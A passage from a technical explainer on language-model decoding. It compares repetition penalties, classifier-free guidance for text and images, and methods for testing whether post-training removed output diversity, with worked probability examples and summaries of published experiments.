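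Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the students' answers were still longer than the teacher's, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. A repetition penalty probably has the same limitation, since it makes the restatement less likely without making the right step easier to find.

Ginart and colleagues tested repetition, frequency and LZ penalties with QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B on AIME and GPQA problems, allowing up to 24,000 tokens per answer. They tried repetition penalties from 1.1 to 1.5 and frequency penalties from 0.1 to 1.0 at temperatures from 0 to 1. Even at its best strength, the repetition penalty left up to about 4% of answers looping at low temperatures, depending on the model and task. The frequency penalty failed badly even at low values. The LZ penalty reduced looping to practically zero, even with greedy decoding, and left accuracy unchanged.

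The LZ penalty's strength needs careful tuning, because in tests 0.1 was sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong. The penalty can also lower a token's score by at most 2.7. With the top-p of 0.95 used in these tests, that is too little to free a model from a loop once it gives every token in the loop a probability above about 99.6%. The LZ penalty presumably works by discouraging repetition before the model becomes that confident.

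### What penalties damage

The frequency penalty failed because good text also repeats words. If "the" makes up 5% of a text, it appears 50 times in 1,000 tokens, and a frequency penalty of just 0.1 subtracts 5 from its logit. This reduces its probability relative to an unused word by a factor of about 150, which grows to about 22,000 after 2,000 tokens. Reasoning traces run to many thousands of tokens, so even spaces and full stops eventually become unusable. In one of Ginart and colleagues' examples, QwQ-32B with a frequency penalty of 0.3 repeated one token until the penalty ruled it out, then moved to another and repeated that.

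Fan, Ma and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Repetition Penalty*, raise the same problem with function words and names, and propose penalising a token only when it appears more often than its usual frequency predicts. Fifty uses of "the" in 1,000 tokens would then not be penalised. They have tested this on only one small model, which they had first trained until its output collapsed. Their version changes the model's output layer during further training, so it is not yet a sampler setting.

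Repetition penalties do the most damage to code and fixed formats, which require repeated brackets, commas and indentation. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fill in 200 real JSON schemas with greedy decoding. The share of valid results was 97% without a penalty, 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. This happens because the penalty pushes a required token with logit z below an unused runner-up if its lead is smaller than z(1 − 1/θ). This model's top logit is typically about 25, so a required bracket has to be some 300 times as likely as the runner-up to still be chosen at θ = 1.3, but only about ten times as likely at θ = 1.1. Even θ = 1.1 lowered the share of programming problems the model solved from 59% to 47%.

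Limiting the penalty to recent text can make things worse, because the most recent tokens are often the ones the format needs next. In llama.cpp, 29% of the JSON was valid at θ = 1.3, but only 12% with the default 64-token window.

Sequence penalties usually do less harm, though studies disagree about how much DRY does. Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY caused no measurable loss on Llama 3 70B in chat, general knowledge or GSM8K, while n-gram blocking lowered accuracy by more than ten points on general knowledge and GSM8K. Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered scores by 2.5 to 14.2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. Their models were much smaller, which may explain some of the difference. Maths solutions also have to copy long expressions from one line to the next, and DRY penalises this copying in the same way as a loop.

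### Choosing a penalty

1. Find out what is repeating. If each answer reads well but the answers resemble each other, switch all penalties off, which means 1 for the multiplicative penalty and 0 for the others. Check the defaults too, since Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, applies a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 unless the user changes it.
2. If single answers loop, raise a very low temperature and loosen top-p before adding a penalty. Reasoning models in particular often need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7.
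3. For stories and chat that still loop, use DRY at its usual values if the program has it. With a hosted model that offers only presence and frequency penalties, start with presence, and keep the frequency penalty for short texts.
4. For code, JSON and tables, avoid penalties on single tokens. A length limit and a second attempt are safer, because a loop is easy to detect and a missing bracket may not be.
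5. Raise the strength in small steps on a fixed set of prompts, recording the share of loops and the share of correct or valid answers. Keep the lowest strength that stops the loops.

A penalty that is too strong usually affects small words first. Articles disappear, sentences run on because the penalty has made the full stop too unlikely, and a character called Marta becomes "the woman", then "the brunette", then "the former nurse". In structured output, the first signs are missing brackets and field names that change between records. Most of these faults get worse as the text gets longer, so a quick check is to compare the first and last 200 words of a long answer. If the opening is normal and the ending is full of rare words, the penalty has probably built up too far, and a presence penalty or DRY is a better choice than a smaller frequency penalty.

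## Using classifier-free guidance

Temperature, truncation and repetition penalties adjust the probabilities from a single run of the model. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) runs the model twice at each step, with and without the prompt or with two different prompts, then exaggerates or reduces the difference between the two results. It was designed to make generated images clearer, even though this made them less varied. In text, CFG usually reduces variety too, but a suitable second prompt can make it increase variety instead.

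### Guidance in image models

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the method for diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. At each step a network estimates the noise. They trained one network to do this both with a label, such as a dog breed, and without one, by hiding the label in a random share of the training examples. To generate an image, they combined the two estimates:

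guided estimate = (1 + w) · (estimate with label) − w · (estimate without label)

When the guidance weight w is 0, the network generates images from the label as usual. A larger w pushes the image away from what the network would draw without a label. If the label is a dog breed, dogs that could pass for another breed become rare.

Ho and Salimans measured the effect of guidance on images with two scores, the Inception score and FID. The Inception score is higher when a classifier recognises the images with confidence. FID compares generated images with real ones as a group, so it gets worse (higher) if the images look wrong or if some kinds are missing. On small images, a guidance strength of w = 0.1 improved FID from 1.8 to 1.55. At w = 4, the Inception score had risen from 54 to 260, but FID had worsened to 26. They also saw less variety in the images, and warned that this could matter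 where some groups are already rare in the data.

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) still describes guidance as suppressing the less common images for a prompt. This loss of diversity may be avoidable, since *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) reports a variant that improves both quality and diversity over the standard method.

### The formula for text

Image models need special training for guidance, but a language model can already continue a text with the prompt removed. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, used this to apply guidance to text. They look for a continuation w that is plausible in itself and from which the prompt c would be easy to guess:

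P(w) · P(c | w)^g

By Bayes' rule, P(c | w) is proportional to P(w | c) / P(w). Substituting this gives P(w | c)^g · P(w)^(1 − g). Applied to one token at a time, the rule becomes

p_new ∝ p_cond^g · p_uncond^(1 − g)

where p_cond is the token's probability given the prompt and the answer so far, and p_uncond is its probability given only the answer so far. The results then have to be rescaled to sum to one. With g = 1 this is ordinary sampling, with g = 0 the model ignores the prompt, and g equals 1 + w in the image formula. Working token by token only approximates the formula for whole texts, just as temperature acts on steps and not on answers.

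Suppose the prompt asks for a metaphor about time, the answer so far is "Time is a", and there are three candidates for the next token.

| Next token | With prompt (g = 1) | Without prompt (g = 0) | g = 0.5 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 60% | 20% | 40% | 75% |
| thief | 30% | 30% | 34% | 22% |
| valuable | 10% | 50% | 26% | 3% |
| Effective number | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

At g = 1.5, "river" gets a weight of 0.6^1.5 / 0.2^0.5 = 1.04, "thief" gets 0.30 and "valuable" gets 0.045. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.38, gives the last column. Stronger guidance favours whatever the prompt made more likely, which here was already the most common metaphor.

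Lowering g to 0.5 increases the effective number, but mostly by bringing back "valuable", which is how the model would continue without the request for a metaphor. A g below 1 therefore adds variety partly by making the model follow the request less closely.

Guidance is closely related to temperature. If the model without its prompt gave every token the same probability, p_uncond would cancel out and guidance would be identical to a temperature of 1/g, so g = 1.5 would act like a temperature of 0.67. Guidance differs from temperature only because p_uncond is not uniform.

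### When stronger guidance adds variety

The second run does not have to use an empty prompt. Sanchez and colleagues also tried negative prompts, which describe what the user does not want. Writing p_main for the probability under the ordinary prompt and p_second for the probability under the other one, the formula can be rearranged as

p_new ∝ p_main · (p_main / p_second)^(g − 1)

When g is above 1, guidance raises a token's score if the main prompt makes that token more likely than the second prompt does. For more variety, the second prompt should therefore favour the stock answer even more than the main prompt does.

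Suppose the main prompt again asks for a metaphor about time, and the second asks for the most common one.

| Next token | Main prompt | Second prompt | Guidance, g = 3 | Guidance, g = 6 | Main prompt, temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 90% | 95% | 58% | 6% | 58% |
| thief | 8% | 3% | 41% | 94% | 26% |
| glacier | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% | 16% |
| Effective number | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

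"Thief" is 2.67 times as likely under the main prompt as under the second. At g = 3 the formula squares this ratio, which multiplies the token's weight by 7.1. "River" loses a tenth of its weight. A temperature of 3 lowers "river" by the same amount, but it also raises "glacier" eightfold, and with a full vocabulary it would raise thousands of junk tokens too. Guidance moves the probability to the alternative that is more likely under the main prompt than under the second.

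Guidance can also change the order of the tokens, which temperature and truncation cannot. Let a be the logarithm of the odds of "river" against "thief" under the main prompt, and b the same under the second prompt. The guided log-odds are a − (g − 1)(b − a), which reach zero at

g = 1 + a / (b − a)

Here a is 2.42 and b is 3.46, so the two tokens are equally likely at g = 3.34. Above that value "thief" is more likely, and at g = 6 it is more dominant than "river" was originally, so raising g further would only replace one stock answer with another.

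Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More to Solve More*, give a general test for whether guidance narrows a distribution. A small amount of guidance lowers the entropy H if the signal it adds is positively correlated with the model's existing logits. Starting from ordinary sampling at g = 1, their result becomes

dH/dg = Cov(ln p_main, ln p_second) − Var(ln p_main)

with both terms averaged over the main distribution. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of the line that best predicts a token's log-probability under the second prompt from its log-probability under the main one. If the slope is above 1, a small increase in g adds variety, and if it is below 1, the increase removes some. The slope is 1.27 for the prompt that asks for the most common metaphor and −0.53 for the empty prompt in the earlier table.

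### Shared blind spots and promoted nonsense

Both runs normally use the same aligned model. If the two prompts produce the same probabilities, their ratio is 1 everywhere and changing g has no effect. In the example, guidance cannot recover "glacier" because the main prompt makes it no more likely than the second prompt does. Combining an aligned model with its base model gives a more independent comparison but requires a second model.

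Very small probabilities cause the opposite problem. Suppose a junk token has a probability of one in a million under the main prompt and one in a billion under the second. The ratio is 1,000, so at g = 3 the token's weight is 0.000001 · 1,000², or 1. The three metaphors have a combined weight of 1.4, so the model would choose the junk token 42% of the time.

Wang and colleagues describe contrastive decoding, a wider family of methods that pick tokens by the difference between two sets of logits. The version described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares a strong model with a weak one and considers only tokens with at least a fixed fraction of the strong model's top probability. This is the min-p rule, applied to the strong model's distribution before the comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggest a mild top-p or top-k filter for a similar purpose in their method.

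The cut has to come before guidance, because guidance makes the junk token one of the most probable. It also has to be looser than usual. In the example, a min-p of 0.1 would remove every token with a probability below 9%, including "thief", the alternative that guidance was meant to promote. A min-p of 0.02 keeps all three metaphors and removes the junk token.

### The first experiments with text

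Sanchez and colleagues wanted models to follow their prompts more closely. They mostly tested base models that are now long outdated. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, g = 1.5 raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy from 73.6% to 81.3%. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the same setting lowered the model's score from 67.1% to 65.5%.

Their programming results are better evidence about variety. They had a small code model, CodeGen-350M, attempt 164 Python problems at a temperature of 0.2. With g = 1.1, the share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 11.0% to 11.8%, but the share it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell from 22.0% to 20.1%. At g = 2, the two figures were 8.6% and 17.6%. Mild guidance improved the typical attempt, but many problems that the model had occasionally solved without guidance were never solved with it.

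Guidance also lowered the average entropy of Falcon 7B's next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7. If those figures use natural logarithms, the effective number of tokens roughly halved. Guidance changed the ranking of the most likely tokens somewhat too. The guided model's entropy was close to that of the instruction-tuned Falcon, but their most likely tokens were largely different.

The test of negative prompts used GPT4All, an early open chatbot. The negative prompt was its default instruction, and the main prompt was the same instruction with a change, such as a request for a sad response. Readers compared guided and ordinary answers without knowing which was which. At g = 3, 75% preferred the guided answer for following the instruction, and its relevance to the user's question did not decline until g reached 4. This shows that a negative prompt can isolate one feature of the main prompt,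 but the readers did not judge variety.

### Guidance aimed at variety

The most direct test comes from Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *G2*. They generate answers one after another and use the earlier ones to steer the next. Three copies of the prompt run in parallel. One is the ordinary prompt, one shows some earlier answers and asks for something different, and one shows the same answers and asks for something similar. The next-token distribution is

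softmax(z + α(z_different − z_similar))

where each z is a set of logits and α is the strength of the guidance. The ordinary prompt never contains the earlier answers, which helps keep the new answer on topic.

They tested this on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many good answers, and collected ten answers per prompt. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Method | Different answers out of ten | Quality score |
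|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 4.02 | 7.97 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 4.63 | 7.69 |
| Temperature 1.5, min-p 0.01 | 5.25 | 7.61 |
| A prompt that shows earlier answers | 6.58 | 4.73 |
| G2, strength 0.3 | 5.80 | 7.79 |

G2 produced more distinct answers than any of the sampling settings and lost less quality. Showing the model its earlier answers in a single prompt produced even more, but quality dropped a lot. On Qwen2.5 7B, G2 raised the number of distinct answers from 3.60 to 5.46. The sampling setting with the best quality, top-k 10 at a temperature of 1.5, reached 4.90 with practically the same quality as G2.

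Removing the "similar" prompt reduced variety more than removing the "different" one. Ruan and colleagues suspect that a model repeats old answers more easily than it produces new ones, so subtracting the repetition gives a clearer signal. This supports using the second prompt to elicit the stock answer.

G2 applies guidance only where the ordinary distribution has an entropy of at least 0.1. Compared with guiding every token, this gave better quality for about the same variety and affected about 45% fewer tokens. But it can skip the places where variety is most lacking. If "river" has a probability of 99% and ten other metaphors share the remaining 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 in natural-log units, so G2 applies no guidance.

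These results are encouraging but limited to small models from 2024. The quality scores came from a reward model, so readers might not agree with them. G2 also uses the earlier answers, which temperature and min-p do not, so the table does not show how well a fixed pair of prompts would work.

Related methods can vary the output or strengthen a particular behaviour. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) lowers the scores of tokens that would make a story resemble earlier stories from the same prompt. *PromptCD* (2026) strengthens a behaviour by contrasting a prompt that encourages it with one that discourages it.

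### Diffusion language models

Some language models use diffusion. Most recent ones start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. Guidance is more established for these models. *Improving Text Style Transfer using Masked Diffusion Language Models with Inference-time Scaling* (2025) uses the same formula as Sanchez and colleagues, with masks replacing the conditioning text in the second run, and describes g as a trade-off between diversity and fidelity. *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025) argues that a fixed, fully masked second input can misdirect the model because it does not adapt as the text fills in.

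*Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (Buzzard, 2025) describes a small model trained to paraphrase Quora questions, which works on token embeddings rather than masks. Lowering g from 1 to 0.75 made the paraphrases more varied (self-BLEU fell from 55 to 44), but they matched the reference answers less well. When asked five times to rephrase a question about a lost Gmail password, the model gave the same sentence three times at g = 2.5. At g = 0.5 all five paraphrases were different, but one was "how do i not i to email?". The test covered only one dataset, and the model was told how long each answer should be.

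Zhang and colleagues tested guidance on LLaDA, a larger masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters. They measured the share of programming problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. Standard guidance barely changed this share on one test, from 41.1% to 41.2%, and lowered it on another, from 48.2% to 45.9%. If guidance had produced a wider range of useful attempts, both figures should have risen.

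Their own method, SAKE, pushes each token away in meaning from the tokens around it, without using a second prompt. It raised the two figures to 55.8% and 56.1%. However, on the first test the unguided model did about as well when they raised its temperature from 0.2 to 0.7, so part of SAKE's gain was available from temperature alone.

The effect of guidance also varies widely between prompts. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) tested the instruction-tuned LLaDA on 13 kinds of task with checkable requirements, using 200 prompts for each and the equivalent of g = 3. Every kind of task included prompts that needed guidance, prompts that succeeded without it and prompts that it harmed. Where guidance helped, most of the benefit came early in generation, and they could often switch it off partway through with little loss. They measured whether the text met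 the requirements, not whether repeated answers differed.

There is therefore little direct evidence on variety. None of these experiments counts the ideas in repeated answers from a current aligned model with g and one fixed second prompt as the only changes. Users can work out from the arithmetic what the second prompt has to do, but they need to test it on their own prompts to find out whether it works.

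### Choosing the second prompt and g

Guidance needs both full sets of logits at every step, so it is mainly an option for people who run a model themselves. The second run also adds computing time. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it made LLaDA about a third slower on average, and about half as fast with prompts of 1,024 tokens. Ruan and colleagues needed 2.5 to 2.7 times the usual time when they ran their three prompts in sequence, but 1.2 to 1.3 times when they ran them together.

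1. Collect a batch of ordinary answers at a temperature of 1 and identify the stock answer.
2. Write a second prompt that makes this answer even more common, for example by asking for the most obvious idea or by showing a few stock answers and asking for another like them. Keep the language, format and length the same as in the main prompt, because guidance amplifies every difference between the two. Add each new token to both runs.
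3. Compare the two prompts before using guidance. If the software shows probabilities, look at the token where the ideas diverge and check that the second prompt raises the odds of the stock answer against the alternatives. Otherwise, sample a batch from each prompt and count the ideas. If the second prompt produces the stock answer less often, guidance will probably make the output more uniform.
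4. Remove unlikely tokens using the main prompt's probabilities, before guidance. A min-p of 0.01 or 0.02 is a cautious start. Check that the alternatives survive the cut.
5. Try g = 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 on the same prompts, and score each batch for quality and number of ideas. Stop when quality falls or when a new answer starts to dominate.
6. For long texts, try returning to g = 1 once the main idea is on the page. This saves the cost of the second run and leaves names and grammar alone. The results from Zhou and colleagues make this plausible, although they did not test it for variety.

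If a guided answer takes twice as much computation as an ordinary one, a fair test of guidance compares ten guided answers with twenty ordinary ones. With the probabilities in the example, ten guided answers at g = 3 would include about four that do not use the river, and twenty ordinary answers would include about two. A single prompt that asks the model to avoid rivers takes less computation than either, so it is worth trying first and checking for the loss of quality that Ruan and colleagues found when they prompted for new answers directly.

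## Testing whether the variety is missing from the model itself

Temperature, truncation, penalties and guidance all adjust probabilities that the model supplies. If a second or third idea has a reasonable share of the probability, the right setting can make it appear more often. If post-training has reduced that share to almost nothing, the text will usually become incoherent before any setting produces the idea. A few batches of answers are enough to tell these cases apart. Researchers disagree about how often post-training removes the alternatives, partly because some of the best-known experiments left truncation on or changed something other than the sampler.

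### The procedure

1. Pick about ten prompts from real use, since one prompt can be unusually narrow. Before collecting anything, write down what counts as an acceptable answer and as a separate idea.
2. Sample each prompt at a temperature of 1 with top-k, top-p, min-p and all penalties switched off. Start every answer in a fresh context. Fifty answers per prompt are enough for a first look, and 150 will usually reveal an idea with a 2% share.
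3. Among the acceptable answers, count the different ideas and note the share of the most common one. Also note what share of all answers was acceptable.
4. Repeat at 1.2, 1.4 and so on until the share of acceptable answers drops below a limit chosen in advance, such as four fifths of its level at a temperature of 1.
5. If the developer has published the base model, sample it on the same prompts, also at a temperature of 1 without truncation, and apply the same standard of acceptability.

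A temperature of 1 without truncation leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the share of each kind of output in a batch sampled this way estimates the model's own probability of producing it. With any other setting, the batch reflects both the model and the sampler. People using a hosted model with fixed settings can still run the test, but their results will describe the whole service rather than the model alone.

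The base model needs a prompt that looks like unfinished text, such as a list of metaphors with the last entry left blank. A few examples help it keep to the format, but they also steer its ideas, so examples from other topics are better. For instance, the list can begin with metaphors for love and hope and end with a blank one for time. The aligned model should get the same list in one extra batch, because otherwise a difference between the two models could come from the prompt.

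### Reading the result

The easiest case to fix is one where the model usually gives the same idea but sometimes gives others that are just as good. Suppose 85% of the acceptable answers compare time to a river, and 5% each compare it to a thief, a tide and a weaver. Nineteen answers give a 95% chance of at least one without a river, so asking for more answers and discarding the repeats may be enough. A higher temperature also helps. If a single token determines the metaphor, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the river's share to 69%.

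Sometimes a higher temperature changes only the wording. The word-based scores rise, but the idea labels stay the same until the answers stop making sense. In this case, the model spreads its probability over several options at the tokens that affect phrasing, but puts very little on alternatives at the tokens that decide the idea. Temperature acts on both kinds of token, and an error at one of the many ordinary tokens usually ruins the text before the idea changes, so raising the temperature further would only add errors.

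In the worst case, the answers are nearly fixed, and 150 of them contain no alternatives. The model may still be able to produce alternatives, whose combined share could be as high as 2% or far smaller. If the river metaphor has a 99.9% share and three other metaphors split the rest, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the river's share only to 98.6%. At a temperature of 1, it would take about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the other three.

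Comparing the aligned model with its base model helps to explain where the narrowness comes from. If the base model also keeps using the river metaphor, post-training is probably not the cause. The prompt may have only one natural answer, or people may mostly write that way. If the base model gives a dozen acceptable metaphors that the aligned model never produces, the variety was lost in post-training. If the base model's extra ideas disappear once the unacceptable answers are removed, the user has lost nothing through post-training.

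### How much alignment narrows each step

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing at the level of tokens. Their measure, the branching factor, is the effective number of next tokens averaged over a generated text:

B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers, and N is the number of tokens in an answer. A model with a branching factor of 3 has as much freedom per token as one that always picks from three equally likely options. They estimated H from 50 sampled answers per prompt. For short answers, they summed the entropy at every step. For long answers, they used the probabilities of the sampled tokens, which give nearly the same average with much less memory.

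They compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, news writing, stories and other tasks. Alignment typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for the first three tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of 1,728 equally likely openings and the aligned model fewer than two. Alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

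The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer, in both base and aligned models. It falls even when the prompt is a string of random characters, so meaning cannot be the whole reason. Yang and colleagues investigated the cause by replacing the text the model had written so far with random tokens and letting it continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. They conclude that a model narrows its options by conditioning on its own words, and that alignment lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper.

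This makes the opening the best place to look for lost variety, and the best place to add some. In another experiment, they took answers from a reasoning model, kept the first 25 or 200 tokens, and had the model write new endings. Accuracy was lower when the new endings started later. Yang's dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), covers the same work and describes a similar experiment in which majority votes gave better results when answers branched early than when they branched late. This makes sense because answers that share their first 200 tokens also share any mistakes in them, which voting cannot correct. For the same reason, each answer in a diagnostic batch should start from scratch.

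### How sensitive aligned models are to decoding

If an aligned model has few options at each step, changing the sampler should make little difference. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and maths questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They used temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, each with and without top-p truncation at 0.9. All models did best with the most restrictive combination and worst with the least restrictive one.

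| Model | Type | Accuracy at 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at 1.0, no truncation | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | aligned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | aligned, reasoning | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | aligned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |

They summarise this as a change of less than 10% for aligned models, compared with up to 31% for base models. That is true of two of the three aligned models, though only just for one of them. The third, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, lost 20%, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter base model. It also lost the most accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 in La Rosa's tests. Within each pair, the aligned version changes less than the base version, but size clearly matters too, so an aligned model can still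 be sensitive to decoding settings.

The table also measures accuracy, not variety. A model could reach the same answer by ten different methods, and its accuracy would not change. When Ruan and colleagues counted distinct answers, they got more from an aligned model with a higher temperature and a loose min-p. So a finding that decoding barely changes an aligned model's accuracy is weak evidence that decoding cannot change the model's ideas.

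### What a low branching factor can hide

A model with a low branching factor can still produce varied output. Suppose a model picks one of ten equally likely ideas with its first token, and that choice fully determines the next 99 tokens. The branching factor is the hundredth root of ten, or about 1.02, which is close to the value of 1 for deterministic output, even though the effective number of ideas is ten. Conversely, a model can have many options at every step and use them all to rephrase one idea.

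The voting results show that an average over tokens can miss large differences in behaviour. At a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.9, the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B had nearly the same branching factor on the science questions (1.31 and 1.28), but the accuracy of single answers varied much more for the base model, with a standard deviation of 27.8 compared with 16.4. The branching factor gave little indication of the size of this difference, although Yang and colleagues call it a strong predictor of such variation and it does rank the 8-billion-parameter models correctly.

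Truncation is another problem. Unless otherwise stated, the branching factors come from text sampled at a temperature of 1 with top-p 0.9, and the entropy covers only the tokens that remain after truncation. If "river" has a probability of 90% and ten other metaphors have 1% each, top-p 0.9 keeps only "river", and the branching factor at this step is exactly 1. Without truncation it would be 1.74, and one answer in ten would use a different metaphor. A reported factor close to 1 therefore does not show that the model has lost the alternatives, because truncation removes the low-probability options that the diagnostic procedure is meant to detect.

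### Starting a base model on an aligned path

Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment narrows a model's output mainly by leading it to openings, such as "Sure", that the base model would already have followed with predictable, low-entropy text. They favour this explanation over the idea that alignment changes how the model continues every text.

To test this, they let the base version of Llama 3 70B write most of each answer. Wherever its most likely token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word, and then the base model continued. Most of these words came early in the answer. The base model's branching factor dropped, which supports the idea that a few words from an aligned model are enough to narrow the range of ways a base model continues.

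The experiment does not cleanly separate style from content. The aligned model supplied words wherever the base model was uncertain, rather than writing a fixed opening phrase, and words at those points often determine a text's content. If a base model is uncertain after "Time is a" and an aligned model adds "river", that word sets the idea as well as the style. The experiment also shows only that aligned words can narrow a base model's output, while a user who wants variety needs to know whether unusual words can widen an aligned model's. The random-token experiment gives some hope that they can, since unexpected text raised the branching factor of aligned models too, but it did not test the quality of the resulting text.

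### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues tracked the loss of variety in 13 seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints across 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
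| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models learned to reason before answering by training on traces from two teacher models. The Instruct models answer directly and learned from a wider range of sources. DPO probably reduced variety less in the Think models because fine-tuning had already left them with little. So the effect of a training method depends on the state of the model beforehand.

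The broader data may even have restored some variety. The Instruct line started from the Think model after fine-tuning, when only 38% of the original score was left, and further fine-tuning on broader data raised that to 62%. This suggests that data can partly reverse the loss, but it is not a controlled test, because the two training sets also differ in format and purpose, and any retraining of a collapsed model might have increased its variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore write that diversity varies along with the data, and they recommend against relying on one or two teacher models. By the end, both lines had about the same amount of variety left, so broader data affected the timing of the loss more than its size.

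RL-Zero skips fine-tuning and DPO and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. It kept almost all of the base model's variety but also many of its weaknesses. Its variants solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for the final Instruct model. On story prompts, the language model acting as judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, while it preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

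Other models lose their variety at other stages. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on stories for OLMo-2, an earlier family from the same developers. In the seven-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 15% and 26%. In a separate set of open checkpoints, fine-tuning lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and then DPO and a common form of reinforcement learning each lowered it to 2.17. Knowing that a model went through DPO, for example, is therefore little help in estimating how much variety it has left.

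### Lost ideas and lost mistakes

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the drop in variety on maths problems remained. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the apparent loss there was faulty code.

These percentages are rough. The researchers' table of average distances implies higher ones, about 70% for the final Think model on maths and 65% on the other set of Python problems, where they state 38%. The difference may come from how they matched prompts, since a prompt counts only if the model solved it at least twice. The order of the tasks is the same either way, with programming lowest and instruction following highest.

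For tasks with checkable answers, voting is another way to check whether a batch contains different attempts or copies of one attempt. Voting takes the most common final answer among the 16, and it helps only if the attempts do not all fail together. On GSM8K it raised the base model from 56% to 80%. The final Think model gained only 0.4 points, but at 93% it had little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. The one from the RL-Zero line gained 15 points from voting. The other, the Think model with its reasoning switched off, gained 7, and its correct answers were about half as varied. A user who has a second model of similar accuracy can make the same comparison without any embeddings.

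### Does suppressing the reasoning test the sampler?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". The main evidence comes from the Think models. They suspected that reasoning first might be narrowing the answers, so they inserted an empty reasoning block to make the models answer at once. Accuracy on hard tasks fell sharply, by 32 points on HumanEval for example, but the answers stayed about as varied on most tasks.

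The paper states that removing the reasoning never restored diversity, but its table contains three exceptions, all summarisation tasks. One of these, TL;DR, consists of Reddit posts, and the other two consist of news articles.

| Task | Base model | Think with reasoning | Think without reasoning | Summaries preferred to the reference, with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% and 13% |
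| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% and 50% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% and 74% |

On TL;DR, the embedding distance doubled and came close to the base model's, but quality also dropped, so some or all of the extra distance may come from poor summaries. Measuring only the acceptable summaries would settle this, but the correction for wrong answers covers only tasks with checkable answers. The exceptions show that a change at inference can change the score substantially on some tasks, but not that switching off the reasoning is a good remedy.

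Removing the reasoning does not test the effect of temperature or truncation. All the main results use a temperature of 0.6 and top-p 0.95, which would hide much of any less common output an aligned model could still produce. The only comparison of sampler settings is in an appendix and covers only the base model. It compares the main settings with those the base model's developers recommend, a temperature of 1.0 and top-p 0.7. Embedding distance was 11% lower at the main settings. Since the drop from the base model to the fine-tuned Think model is 62%, the paper argues that the choice of temperature cannot account for the gap.

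That is a fair defence of the comparison between models, but it doesn't show what an aligned model would do at a higher temperature. The recommended setting also raises the temperature while tightening top-p, and these have opposite effects on variety. The 11% therefore probably understates the effect of temperature alone, even for the base model. The study shows that post-training greatly reduced variety under one restrictive setting, but the broader conclusion about inference needs other evidence.

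### What the Hivemind experiments tested

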